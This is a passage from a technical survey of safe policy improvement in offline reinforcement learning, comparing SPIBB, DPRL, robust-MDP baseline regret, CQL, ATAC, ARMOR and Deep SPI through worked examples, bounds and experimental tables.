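They then repeated the Wet Chicken experiment with settings that made the guarantee meaningful, including a budget of 0.01, which allows a loss of 8. They compared two versions of the repaired algorithm with DUIPI, a method that subtracts a multiple of each value's estimated standard deviation. The table gives the average return over the worst 1% of 10,000 repetitions. The baseline's return was 29.5, so the guaranteed minimum for both repaired versions was 21.5.

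| Records in the log | Repaired, Hoeffding | Repaired, empirical Bernstein | DUIPI | DUIPI's guaranteed minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The repaired method achieved a clear improvement with a million records in total, whereas SPIBB would need 1.8 million for each state-action pair to give the same guarantee. The empirical Bernstein version did better because many returns vary far less than their possible range allows. Halving the budget raised the guaranteed minimum to 25.5 but reduced that version's result at a million records from 35.4 to 33.2.

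Every bound held in all the repetitions, which suggests that the bounds are loose. The guarantee is less secure than it appears from the table, because each log was one long record in which the returns after successive visits overlap and so are not independent. DUIPI's much tighter minimum also depends on an approximate variance that ignores correlations, and on the assumption that values are normally distributed.

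### Changing only well-observed decisions

SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB both need the baseline's probabilities. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, remove this requirement by leaving most decisions to whoever makes them now. Their algorithm, DPRL, works as follows when states can be counted:

1. For each state, average the returns that followed it in the log. Do the same for each action taken there.
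2. Keep an action if it has at least N∧ records and its average is no lower than the state's.
3. Call a state with at least one such action a *decision point*. In every other state, defer to the existing policy.
4. Build a smaller model that jumps from one decision point to the next, using the recorded rewards and delays in between, and find the best choice among the kept actions.

In the ordering example, the average over all 67 records is 1.21. Small orders average less than that, and large orders have too few records. Only medium orders qualify, so the new policy always places a medium order.

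This drops the large orders without knowing their value, which made Π≤b-SPIBB unsafe. DPRL can safely drop them because it compares medium orders with the state's overall average, which already includes large orders as often as the old policy placed them. Its guarantee is therefore relative to the policy that produced the log. If the organisation now uses a different policy, as in that example, the guarantee does not cover a comparison with that policy.

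DPRL also works when a good action leads to many different states, each with few records. A method that penalises uncertain states may avoid such an action. DPRL needs only enough examples of the action itself, because it averages the outcomes that followed it.

With rewards that are never negative, the theorem limits the loss to

(V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( ln(C/δ) / N∧ ),

where C is the number of pairs with at least N∧ records. The last line of the proof has 2N∧ in place of N∧, but the steps before it support only the weaker form given here. There is a second slip. The proof adds up the failure probabilities of C pairs, although the log determines which pairs those are. Using the total number of pairs, |S||A|, avoids that problem and costs little because the number is inside a logarithm.

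For the grid, with all 100 pairs, the formula requires about 304,000 records per changed action, less than a hundredth of SPIBB's 32.8 million. Most of the reduction comes from the constant, which is 1 instead of 32. Even so, 304,000 records per changed action is far more than most organisations have. Sharma and colleagues chose N∧ = 20 by experiment for their own 100-state grid. At that value, the formula would allow a loss of 12 in the smaller grid.

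The main practical test of DPRL used intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. The policy could choose among 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Training used 500 patient histories with 28,944 steps, and the final evaluation used 1,000 others. With N∧ = 50, DPRL deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, so doctors could review its short list of changes much faster than a complete policy. It was the only method whose estimated value was higher than the doctors', although the estimate came from records and no patient received the new treatment.

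Those patient states were continuous, so the algorithm counted similar states within a fixed distance. This adds an error to the guarantee. The error depends on how much values differ between neighbouring states, which we can't read directly from the log.

### What counts as a state

The required count applies to each state separately, so the definition of a state can matter more than the choice of bound. A shop with two products and 25 stock levels for each has 625 combined states. If the products' stocks change independently, the shop can pool its records and learn about each product separately, using only 25 states for each. Wienhöft and colleagues cite earlier work in which knowing such structure reduced the data needed for safe policy improvement.

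Hidden information increases the amount of data needed. If today's observation does not determine what will happen next, the policy may need yesterday's as well. With 25 possible observations, there are 625 pairs, and each needs its own records.

### Choosing a version and reporting the threshold

If an organisation knows its baseline policy and that policy varies its actions, SPIBB with a tuned threshold is a sensible way to produce a candidate. Soft-SPIBB may produce a better one, and its faulty proof is no reason to exclude it, because the guarantee has to come from elsewhere with either method. The lower-bound test on held-out data can supply that guarantee, as long as the organisation compares thresholds on a different part of the log.

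If people made the recorded decisions, DPRL is the better choice, particularly if people will keep making most decisions. An organisation that cannot hold back any data has to rely on a theorem. It should calculate the allowed loss for DPRL and the repaired Soft-SPIBB before training, and keep the baseline if both are too large to accept.

A report on a tuned policy should give the threshold, the other values tried, and the data or simulator used to choose among them. It should also give the loss that the theorem allows at that threshold, next to the range of possible returns. For the grid, the report should say that N∧ = 10 worked well in simulation, but that the theorem allows a loss of up to 181 when returns range from 0 to 1. Calling the policy "safe with 95% confidence" would be misleading, even though the theorem holds at δ = 0.05.

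A manager can better judge the risk if the report also gives the share of decisions that the new policy changes and the smallest number of records behind any of those changes. If the results depend heavily on the threshold, the report should show them for neighbouring values too.

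## Choosing a policy against every model the data allow

SPIBB uses the counts in a log to decide which actions a new policy may change. Petrik and colleagues instead use the counts to work out how wrong the estimated model could be, then look for a policy that does at least as well as the baseline in every plausible model. The new policy may change any action, as long as the policy as a whole meets this condition.

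### From a log to a set of models

In the ordering example, the log held 40 small orders from one state. The estimated probabilities of zero, low, medium and high stock the next morning were 0.10, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15. The true probabilities may be different. The *L1 distance* between two sets of probabilities is the sum of the absolute differences between them. Petrik and colleagues limit the distance between the true and estimated probabilities for each state-action pair to

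e(s, a) = √( (2/N(s, a)) · ln( |S||A| · 2^|S| / δ ) ).

The limit holds for all state-action pairs at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The model set consists of every transition table within e(s, a) of the estimate for each pair. Petrik and colleagues treat the rewards as known.

Suppose the four stock levels are the only states. With three order sizes and δ = 0.05, e is 0.64 for the 40 small orders, 0.81 for the 25 medium ones and 2.87 for the 2 large ones. Two sets of probabilities can be at most 2 apart, so the log is consistent with any probabilities for what follows a large order.

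The formula assumes a fixed number of independent samples for each pair. In a real log, the counts depend on earlier events, so an organisation that needs an exact δ has to use a bound that allows for this dependence.

If the true model is in the set, any policy's true return is at least its lowest return over the set. This bound holds for every policy at once, so the organisation can learn from the whole log without holding back data for a test. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets the proof of the bound as an exercise.

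### Planning for the worst model

A *robust Markov decision process* has a set of possible transition tables instead of a single one. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return,

max_π min_M J(π, M),

where M is any model in the set. This resembles a game in which the organisation picks a policy and an opponent then picks the model that is worst for it.

The game is much easier to solve if the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state-action pair independently. A set that allows this is called *state-action rectangular*. The set above is rectangular in this sense because each pair has its own e.

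Suppose a small order earns an immediate reward of 1, γ is 0.95, and the four stock levels have the values in the table. With an e of 0.64, the opponent can move 0.32 of the probability, because the L1 distance counts each amount twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The opponent takes this probability from the best outcomes first and moves it to the worst outcome, zero stock.

| Next morning's stock | Value | Estimated probability | Worst-case probability |
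| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Low | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| High | 10 | 0.15 | 0 |

The average value of the next state falls from 5.5 to 2.63. A small order is therefore worth about 6.2 (1 + 0.95 × 5.5) in the estimated model and about 3.5 (1 + 0.95 × 2.63) in the worst case. With 160 records in the same proportions, e would be 0.32 and the worst-case value would be about 4.7.

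This calculation is called a worst-case backup. An algorithm does it for every pair, finds the best choice in each state, and uses the new values in the next round. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ (*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2023), so at γ = 0.95, 90 rounds leave less than 1% of it. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives a method that makes each backup almost as fast as an ordinary one.

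Rectangular sets are convenient but pessimistic. The opponent can choose the worst probabilities in every state at the same time, even if a common cause, such as the supplier's reliability, links them. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compared one policy's worst-case return on sets that link the states and on sets that treat each state separately. At three levels of uncertainty, the return was 50.3, 41.7 and 35.6 with linked states, and 45.8, 37.4 and 31.5 with separate ones.

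But linking states can make the problem much harder. Grand-Clément shows that for general sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every large problem of this kind in a practical amount of time.

### Judging both policies under the same model

A good worst case does not show that a policy beats the baseline. Suppose the log leaves only two possible models.

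| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Worst-case return | Worst-case gain over the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Candidate A | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Candidate B | 8 | 5 | 5 | −2 |

Candidate A is better than the baseline in both models. A cautious manager might still reject it because its worst return, 5, is below the baseline's best return, 10, but the baseline would also fail this test if compared with itself.

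Comparing the two worst cases leads to the opposite mistake. Candidate B passes because its worst return is 5 and the baseline's is 4, even though its return is 2 below the baseline's if model 1 is true. An ordinary robust MDP also ranks A and B equally, since both have a worst-case return of 5.

Petrik and colleagues avoid both mistakes by judging the two policies under the same model and maximising the worst-case difference:

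max_π min_M [ J(π, M) − J(π_b, M) ].

They call this minimising *robust baseline regret*. The uncertainty the log leaves about situations that both policies face can largely cancel out, as noise does in the shop's paired replay.

In the paper's example, the first step is well understood, and there the baseline earns 0 and a better policy earns 1. Both policies then face the same gamble, worth 10 in one model and −10 in the other. The separate comparison rejects the better policy because its worst total, −9, is below the baseline's best, 10. The same-model comparison shows that the better policy earns 1 more than the baseline in both models.

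The baseline's worst-case difference is zero, so the best policy's worst-case difference cannot be negative. If the true model is in the set, that policy is at least as good as the baseline in the real environment, with no allowance ζ.

Unlike SPIBB's theorem, this reasoning does not require the baseline to have collected the log. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proves the guarantee for any reference policy, provided that the true model is in the set and the reference is among the policies the learner may choose. In the paper's example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells and can earn 0.1 at the left end or 1.0 at the right end. The log contains only moves to the left, while the reference policy always goes right.

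Maximising the worst-case return would send the agent left, where it is certain to get 0.1. But in some models that fit the log, the right end gives a much larger reward, and a policy that goes left does much worse than the reference policy. To avoid this, the learner copies the reference policy wherever the log has no data.

The principle also applies to uncertainty from sources other than small samples. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses it for one-step decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, when unrecorded causes may have distorted the log. For each kind of patient, the method calculates the range of treatment effects that the unrecorded causes allow. If the range includes zero, the best policy keeps the baseline's decision.

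### Why the best policy may be random

An ordinary robust MDP with a state-action rectangular set always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Petrik and colleagues show that this is not true when the aim is to beat a baseline. Their example has two possible models, and the baseline returns 2 in the first and 1 in the second. An improved policy can choose between two actions.

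| Action | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Gain in model 1 | Gain in model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Neither action alone guarantees any gain. If the policy takes the first action with probability p, its expected gain is p in model 1 and 1 − p in model 2. The smaller of the two is largest at p = 1/2, so choosing between the actions by a fair coin toss guarantees an expected gain of 1/2. A search limited to fixed actions would find no guaranteed improvement and could do no better than return the baseline.

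The guarantee applies to the average over coin tosses, since on any one occasion the chosen action may bring no gain. Grand-Clément also points out that random choices are hard to explain to practitioners, for example in medicine. A hospital might give up this guaranteed gain to keep a policy that treats identical patients the same way.

### How far the result can be from the best policy

The new policy may still be much worse than π*, the best policy in the true environment. Write ē(π) for the average model error e over the states and actions that π visits there. Petrik and colleagues prove that the shortfall, J(π*) − J(π), is at most the smaller of

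(2γR_max / (1 − γ)²) · [ ē(π*) + ē(π_b) ]

and J(π*) − J(π_b), the baseline's own shortfall.

With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of the bracket is 760. Even if both average errors were 0.01, the first limit would be 15.2, which is large when returns range from −20 to 20. Reducing e to 0.01 in the four-state example would take about 165,000 records of each pair. For realistic logs, the second limit is usually the useful one, and it only restates the guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline.

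The bound shows where data matter most, because it depends on errors along the paths of two policies, π* and the baseline. If a learner instead treats the estimated model as exact, the corresponding bound depends on the largest error anywhere, and the learner's policy is not guaranteed to match the baseline.

But Petrik and colleagues prove the same bound for an ordinary robust MDP followed by the separate comparison, even though that method rejects the better policy in the gamble. The bound therefore does not reflect the advantage of comparing both policies under the same model.

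### Why the exact problem is hard, and an approximation

Minimising baseline regret is NP-hard even though the model set is rectangular. In an ordinary robust MDP, the opponent can work one state at a time, making each state as bad as possible for one policy. Here it must find a single model that is bad for the candidate and good for the baseline. In a state that both policies visit, worse transitions may hurt both. Which policy they hurt more depends on how often each one gets there, and therefore on the opponent's choices in other states, so the opponent cannot treat the states separately. Finding the worst model is NP-hard even for a fixed candidate.

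The problem becomes tractable if the consequences of all the baseline's actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same in every model, so subtracting it does not affect which policy is best, and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP.

The approximate algorithm of Petrik and colleagues assumes this is the case. It sets e(s, a) to zero for the action the baseline takes in each state, keeps the other errors, and solves the resulting robust MDP. They give two reasons for this. The baseline often generates the log, which may then contain many examples of its actions, and errors in the model often affect both policies similarly.

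The assumption can break the guarantee. Suppose the baseline rarely reaches a certain state, and the action it took there happened to go well on both recorded visits. The algorithm treats those two results as exact. A policy that reaches that state more often can then perform better than the baseline in every model the algorithm considers and still do worse in reality.

The first justification is also in tension with finding improvements. If the whole log came from a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state, the log has no record of any other action in that state. In the worst case, every new action then leads to the worst possible state, so the algorithm will rarely choose one. To find improvements, it needs data from another policy or outside knowledge of the environment. Each of the two experiments used one of these.

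### What the experiments found

The experiments compared the approximate algorithm with three others. The first solved the estimated model as if it were exact. The second solved an ordinary robust MDP and kept the baseline unless the new policy's worst case exceeded the baseline's best case. The third, the *reward-adjusted* method, subtracted γR_max e(s, a)/(1 − γ) from each reward, solved the estimated model, and applied a similar test.

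The reward-adjusted method is simple and safe but even more cautious than the robust one. Its penalty treats every error as if it could change the future return by the largest possible amount. For the 40 small orders, with rewards of at most 1, the penalty is 12.2, while the worst-case backup reduced their value by 2.7.

The first test was a grid that represented customers using a website. Its 12 columns were stages of the visit and its 3 rows were customer states such as satisfaction. A policy could take four actions, and rewards depended on the column and ranged from −3 to 5. Attempts to move a customer one stage forwards or backwards failed 90%, 20% or 30% of the time, depending on the row. The baseline was the best policy that ignored the rows. A policy that acted at random collected up to 3,000 samples.

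Averaged over 40 runs, the approximate algorithm reliably improved on the baseline and did much better than the others when there were few samples. Solving the estimated model could give a policy significantly worse than the baseline. The two cautious methods' weak results are unsurprising, because a policy can hardly pass the separate comparison when the errors are so large. At δ = 0.05, even 3,000 samples spread evenly over the grid's 144 pairs would leave e at about 1.8, close to its maximum of 2.

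In the second test, the policy bought and sold electricity using a battery that wore out with use. Petrik and colleagues knew how the battery behaved, so they only had to estimate the transitions between 10 price levels from the log, instead of those for 1,000 state-action pairs. They built the baseline by solving a simpler version with three price levels. The approximate algorithm did best in most cases, while the ordinary robust method did about as well as solving the estimated model. The results are plotted on a scale from −0.20 to 0.15 that is labelled as a percentage, so all the differences were tiny if the label is correct.

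These averages are encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because a good average can include bad runs, as it did for several methods in the SPIBB experiments. Even if all 40 grid runs had beaten the baseline, the true failure rate could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. For the battery test, which had only 5 runs, it could be as high as 45%.

### The objections from SPIBB's authors

Laroche and colleagues left the approximate algorithm out of their comparisons for three reasons. They mainly object to its assumption that the baseline's transitions have no error. Because all their baselines gave every action some probability, the algorithm would have set every error to zero and turned into unrestricted learning. They also argue that, except on simple tasks, it is too slow for the many repetitions needed to measure safety. Finally, it needs a strict safety test to keep its guarantee, and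 that test consistently failed in their experiments.

They ran the ordinary robust method on their 5 × 5 grid, where it fell back on the baseline for every log of fewer than 50,000 recorded runs. Without the safety test, its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, instead of heading for the goal. This policy did worse on average than unrestricted learning, and its worst 1% of results were too low to appear on the plot.

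The reward-adjusted method had a similar problem. With the settings used, the theory required a penalty of about 100/√N(s, a). The tuned version that did well on the grid used a penalty about 33,000 times smaller, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it.

The objection to the zero-error assumption is sound. The algorithm was designed for baselines that take one fixed action in each state, and even with such baselines the assumption can fail in rarely visited states, so an organisation should not treat the algorithm's output as certified.

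The failure on the grid, however, is evidence against maximising the worst-case return, not against the same-model objective. The estimated model is always in the set, and a log collected by the baseline will usually include runs that reach the goal. A policy that stays in the middle earns nothing, so it would score well below zero on the same-model objective, while the baseline scores zero.

The exact objective does not need the strict safety test either, because its solution can never score below the baseline. That test protects methods that optimise something else. Laroche and colleagues did not evaluate the exact objective, and nobody could be sure of solving it for sizeable problems.

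That difficulty limits what a better approximation can certify. Bhardwaj and colleagues train a policy and an adversarial model against each other, which keeps the errors in the baseline's transitions. But if the search misses the worst model, it overstates the guaranteed gain. The separate comparison never overstates it, because the candidate's worst case minus the baseline's best case is at most the true worst-case gain. An organisation can therefore use an approximate search to find a candidate, then certify it with the separate comparison if the model set is small enough, or with a held-out test otherwise.

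## Keeping the guarantee with neural networks and large state spaces

Counts and explicit model sets only work if the same states recur in the data. Suppose the shop wants its rule to use each of the last seven days' sales as well as the stock on the shelf. If each of these eight numbers can be anything from 0 to 60, there are about 190 trillion states, but the shop has only about 2,800 days of records, so hardly any state occurs twice. SPIBB would treat every action as rare and return the old rule, and the model set of Petrik and colleagues would allow almost any transition probabilities.

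A neural network can learn from such a log because a record of one state also changes its estimates for similar states. SPIBB-DQN combines a network with approximate counts, but SPIBB's theorem does not apply to it. Other methods use no counts and instead bias the network's value estimates downward where data are scarce, so the learned policy tends to avoid actions that rarely appear in the log.

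Their proofs replace counts with assumptions about the *function class*, the set of value functions the network can represent. The usual assumption, *realisability*, is that this set contains the true value function of every policy the learner might consider. Nobody can check this from the log, because the true value functions are unknown.

### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

Many older proofs also assume a limit on how much more often any policy could reach a state and action than the log does. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, object that this assumption is hard to verify because it covers every possible policy. Doctors may never have tried a treatment with a poor prognosis, so a policy's frequency relative to the log's can be infinite even if the log is full of good decisions. Their method estimates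 how densely the log covers each state-action pair and gives any pair below a threshold a value of zero, which is the lowest possible value if returns can't be negative. It then aims for the best policy that stays within the covered region, and its error depends on how accurate the density estimate is.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs no density estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the ordinary training objective, which takes about 20 lines of code. The network minimises

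α · ( E_π[Q] − E_log[Q] ) + ½ · E_log[ (Q − target)² ].

Here E_π[Q] is the average value of the actions the new policy would choose in the logged states, and E_log[Q] is the average value of the logged actions. The target is the recorded reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. The penalty lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of logged actions. If α is large enough, the network's average value for the policy in each logged state is a lower bound on the true average, although its values for individual actions can still be too high.

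Kumar and colleagues show that, with exact tables in place of networks, this is the same as maximising

Ĵ(π) − (α / (1 − γ)) · E[D(s)], where D(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · ( π(a|s) / π̂_b(a|s) − 1 ).

Ĵ is the return in the estimated model, π̂_b(a|s) is the share of the records in state s that contain action a, and the average is over the states that π visits in that model. D is zero if π matches those shares.

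In the ordering example, the log held 40 small, 25 medium and 2 large orders from one state. If we treat that state as a single decision with no later steps, the best policies under the penalty are as follows.

| Order | Share of the log | Estimated value | Probability, α = 1 | Probability, α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.37 | 1.4 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
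| Large | 0.03 | 3.0 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

With α = 0.1, the policy places large orders ten times as often as the log does, based on two records. The policy is worse than the logged behaviour if large orders are actually worth less than 0.5. The penalty depends on the shares, not the counts, so 200 large orders out of 6,700 would give the same policy. The user therefore has to choose α to suit the amount of data. The theory allows a smaller α as the log grows, but it does not give a value that a team using a neural network could calculate.

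The improvement theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is at most ζ below that of π̂_b, where

ζ = 2 · [ C_r / (1 − γ) + γR_max C_T / (1 − γ)² ] · E[ √( |A| · (D(s) + 1) / N(s) ) ] − [ Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂_b) ].

N(s) is the number of records in state s. C_r and C_T cover sampling errors in the rewards and transitions, and they grow as δ shrinks. The proof assumes exact tables and a log in which every action has been tried in every recorded state. With a modest number of states, an organisation can calculate or bound every term. With images or continuous measurements, N(s) is almost always 0 or 1, and the formula gives no useful bound. Kumar and colleagues extend their lower bound on a policy's value to linear models and an idealised kind of neural network, but they state this improvement theorem only for the estimated model built from the log.

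The theorem allows a large loss even in the exact case. Suppose γ = 0.95, the rewards are known exactly and lie between −1 and 1, there are four actions, the log has 10,000 records of every state, and C_T is only 1. For a policy that chooses actions in the same proportions as the log, the theorem allows a loss of 15.2, although that policy loses nothing. *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) penalises the values of unfamiliar states instead of actions and proves a theorem of the same form.

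### Scoring a policy against the one that made the log

A different objective removes the error at the baseline. Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC), which Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trains two networks against each other. The *actor* is the policy and the *critic* estimates values. For each policy π, the critic f minimises

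L(π, f) + β · E(π, f), where L(π, f) = E_log[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ].

L is the average advantage, according to f, of the policy's actions over the logged ones. E measures how badly f fits the recorded rewards and transitions, and β is the weight on E. The critic is the value function that rates the policy lowest relative to the logged behaviour while still roughly fitting the data. The actor chooses the policy with the highest L when each policy is evaluated by the critic chosen for it.

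If we ignore sampling error, this objective can't select a policy worse than the behaviour policy μ.

1. If π = μ, the logged actions are draws from π itself. The averages of f(s, π) and f(s, a) are then equal for every f, so μ scores exactly zero and no critic can lower its score.
2. For any other policy, one function available to the critic is the true value function Q^π. It fits the data perfectly, so E(π, Q^π) = 0, and L(π, Q^π) equals (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(μ)). The critic picks the minimum, so the policy's score is at most this amount.
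3. The actor picks the policy with the highest score, which is at least the zero that μ would get. Its true gain is at least its score divided by 1 − γ, so the gain can't be negative.

Step 2 requires realisability, and step 3 requires that the actor network can represent μ. Neither step depends on β, so the result holds for any β ≥ 0. At β = 0, the critic does not use the rewards and the method only imitates the log. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an organisation could start at β = 0 and raise it gradually in live use.

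With N independent records, the guarantee becomes approximate. With high probability,

J(μ) − J(π) ≤ c · [ (V_max / (1 − γ)) · √(d/N) + βV_max² d / ((1 − γ)N) ] + regret.

Here d measures the size of the two function classes, c is a constant that the theorem does not specify, and the regret measures the actor's failure to find the best policy. The bound does not include coverage because it compares the new policy with the one that made the log. To come close to a given better policy, however, the method needs a log that covers that policy's states and actions. The error relative to that better policy shrinks with the cube root of N, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

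In one experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for β from 0.01 to 10. A version that maximised the worst-case return itself did so only for a narrow range of β. On a log that mixed average and expert hopping, ATAC's final policy scored 111.9 and the other version's scored 46.5.

These scores come from D4RL, a set of benchmark logs on which 0 is roughly random play and 100 is expert play. The same comparison included CQL and plain imitation by a neural network.

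| Log | Behaviour policy | Imitation | CQL | ATAC, final policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium skill | 44.2 | 29.0 | 86.6 | 85.6 |
| Walker, replayed training data | 14.8 | 11.3 | 32.6 | 92.5 |
| Robot hand, pen, human data | 207.8 | 34.4 | 37.5 | 53.1 |
| Robot hand, door, human data | 28.6 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| Robot hand, moving a ball, human data | 86.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

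Kumar and colleagues reported the results on human data as a success because CQL did better than imitation, but the people who produced the data did far better than either. CQL's published score was lower than the behaviour policy's on 11 of the 24 logs, and ATAC's final policy scored lower than the behaviour policy on 10. Even when Cheng and colleagues picked ATAC's best saved policy from each run, it scored lower than the behaviour policy on all eight logs made from human demonstrations or from a mixture of demonstrations and imitation.

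Cheng and colleagues suspect that the actor network could not represent the behaviour policy on those logs. The poor imitation scores fit this explanation, but too little data could also explain them. This is a serious problem for safe policy improvement because the baseline is often a person, such as a doctor or a clerk, and the assumption that the network can represent the baseline is most doubtful there. The results also overstate ATAC's performance because the team chose β for each log by trying policies in the simulator, as was done for SPIBB's threshold.

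### An arbitrary reference policy

ATAC's guarantee, like DPRL's, is relative to the policy that generated the log. Cheng and colleagues mention that a learned model of the environment could supply the critic's values. ARMOR, in which Bhardwaj and colleagues train a policy against an adversarial model, uses such a model, and its guarantee can be relative to any reference policy.

Its model set contains every model in a chosen class that fits the logged data almost as well as the best one. It then maximises the worst-case gain over the reference policy across these models, as Petrik and colleagues do.

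The guarantee requires the policy class to contain the reference policy and the set of environments that fit the data to contain the true one, so the cut-off for a good fit can't be too strict. As with ATAC, only the promise to compete with a better policy depends on coverage. The method also needs to know what the reference policy would do in any simulated state, which is easy to compute if the reference is an ordering program. If it is a clerk, a learned imitation has to take the clerk's place, and the guarantee is then only that the new policy will do no worse than the imitation.

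The organisation can calculate how well each model fits the log and the smallest gain found in the search. But it can't prove that gradient descent found the worst model in the set, or use the log to establish that the set contains the true environment.

### Guarantees for a policy that keeps collecting data

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2026) extends safe policy improvement to online learning, in which a policy repeatedly acts, collects new data and changes slightly. A network turns each observation, such as a game screen, into a compact description. A *world model* then predicts the next description and the reward.

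Their theorem limits the policy ratio: no action's new probability divided by its old one may exceed a number D, which must be below 1/γ. With that limit, the true gain from one update is at least the gain predicted by the world model, minus

ζ = L̄ · ( ℓ_R/γ + K ℓ_P ) · [ 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ].

L̄ is the average length of an episode under the old policy. ℓ_R and ℓ_P are the world model's average errors in predicting rewards and transitions, measured on the old policy's own data. K measures how sharply values can change between similar descriptions. The ratio limit is needed because a model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in states the old policy rarely visits. If the new policy can't visit those states much more often, the errors there still have little effect.

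The formula requires very accurate models. At γ = 0.99, D must be below about 1.01. With D = 1.005 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the average reward error must be below 3.3 millionths to keep ζ under 1, even if the model predicts transitions perfectly.

Delgrange and colleagues also give a version that uses measured errors, provided the compact descriptions come from a finite list. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, δ is 0.05, and the other settings are the same, keeping the sampling allowance to 10, a tenth of the largest possible return, takes about 530 trillion transitions. This figure uses the formula in the proof because the printed theorem misplaces a bracket.

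The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on PPO, a standard online method that removes the incentive for large policy changes but does not prevent them. DeepSPI applies the same mechanism to the world model's errors, so that learning a better description doesn't change the policy too much either. Delgrange and colleagues tested it on 57 Atari games, repeating the previous action 30% of the time to make the games less predictable. Over eight runs per game, DeepSPI had higher combined scores than PPO and DeepMDP, an earlier method that trains a world model without restricting its effect on the policy. DeepSPI also had lower transition errors than DeepMDP and about the same reward errors. Training took about an hour per run, compared with 17 minutes for PPO.

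These results are good evidence that the algorithm learns well, but they don't test the guarantee. The Atari runs used a clipping limit of 0.1, which leaves an incentive for ratios up to 1.1, while the theorem requires ratios below 1.01. The reported scores also don't show how often an update made a policy worse. When the team trained policies entirely inside the world model, the case the theorem describes, the median score fell below the other methods'.

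An experiment in a small maze matched the theory more closely, because the team kept the incentive within the theorem's limit. An action that was very good in the cell at the end of one corridor was very bad in the cell at the end of another. PPO's network represented both cells identically, and its policy reached a return of only about 4.8. DeepSPI distinguished the cells and reached about 8.

Unlike a guarantee based on a fixed log, an online guarantee compares each new policy with the previous one, so a small allowed loss can recur at every update. Each new policy also runs in the real environment before the next correction. But the learner can take many small steps and measure its model's errors again after each one. If an action's probability can rise by 1% of its current value per update, 100 updates can multiply it by 2.7, but each update needs data from the policy before it. A fixed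 log has data only from the original policy, so after the first step, the errors measured from it are no longer for the states the theorem requires.

### Several small steps from the same log

A learner can still take several improvement steps without new data, but doing so is risky. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) starts from TD3+BC, a simple method that maximises a critic's value minus a penalty for moving away from the logged actions, and replaces its single policy with a chain of up to four. Each policy in the chain is penalised for moving away from the one before it, and only the last is deployed.

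The comparison of chains used nine D4RL logs of simulated walking and running, with four runs per setting. The strength T is the total weight on improvement, divided equally among the steps.

| Strength T | Average score, one step | Average score, four steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

One step is nearly enough if the strength is low. Four steps work across a much wider range of strengths, but at strengths above 1.5, 25% of the combinations of log and strength still had an average score below 20, compared with 54% for one step.

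The reason for the benefit is unclear. A control experiment penalized all the later policies for moving away from the first policy in the chain, and the average score hardly changed. The benefit may come partly from the first policy, which takes a smaller step and supplies the values for training the critic. With a different learning method, longer chains sometimes collapsed on expert data where one step did well. Choi and colleagues identified the good ranges of T after seeing the scores, and values of T chosen on some kinds of robot gave mixed results on others.

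Their theorem has the same gap as the others. For a fixed critic, it shows that the improvement is at least a sum of squared distances between successive policies, minus the optimisation errors and 2ϵ, where ϵ is the critic's error. An organisation can measure the distances, but not ϵ. This improvement is also averaged over the logged states, whereas the new policy's return depends on the states it will reach.

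### What an organisation can check before deployment

A *computable certificate* is a number that an organisation can calculate from its data and compare with the baseline. A *conditional theorem* is a result that holds if certain assumptions do. The same theorem can provide a certificate or only a conditional result, depending on whether anyone can evaluate its terms.

| Method | Calculable from the log | Not established by the log |
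| --- | --- | --- |
| CQL with a network | Estimated values, strength of the penalty | Whether α is large enough for those values to be lower bounds |
| ATAC | The policy's score against the trained critic | Realisability, whether a worse critic exists, regret |
| ARMOR | Each model's fit, smallest gain found | Whether the class contains the true environment, whether a worse model exists |
| Deep SPI, finite descriptions | Model errors, episode length | Largest policy ratio, if the list is too long to search |
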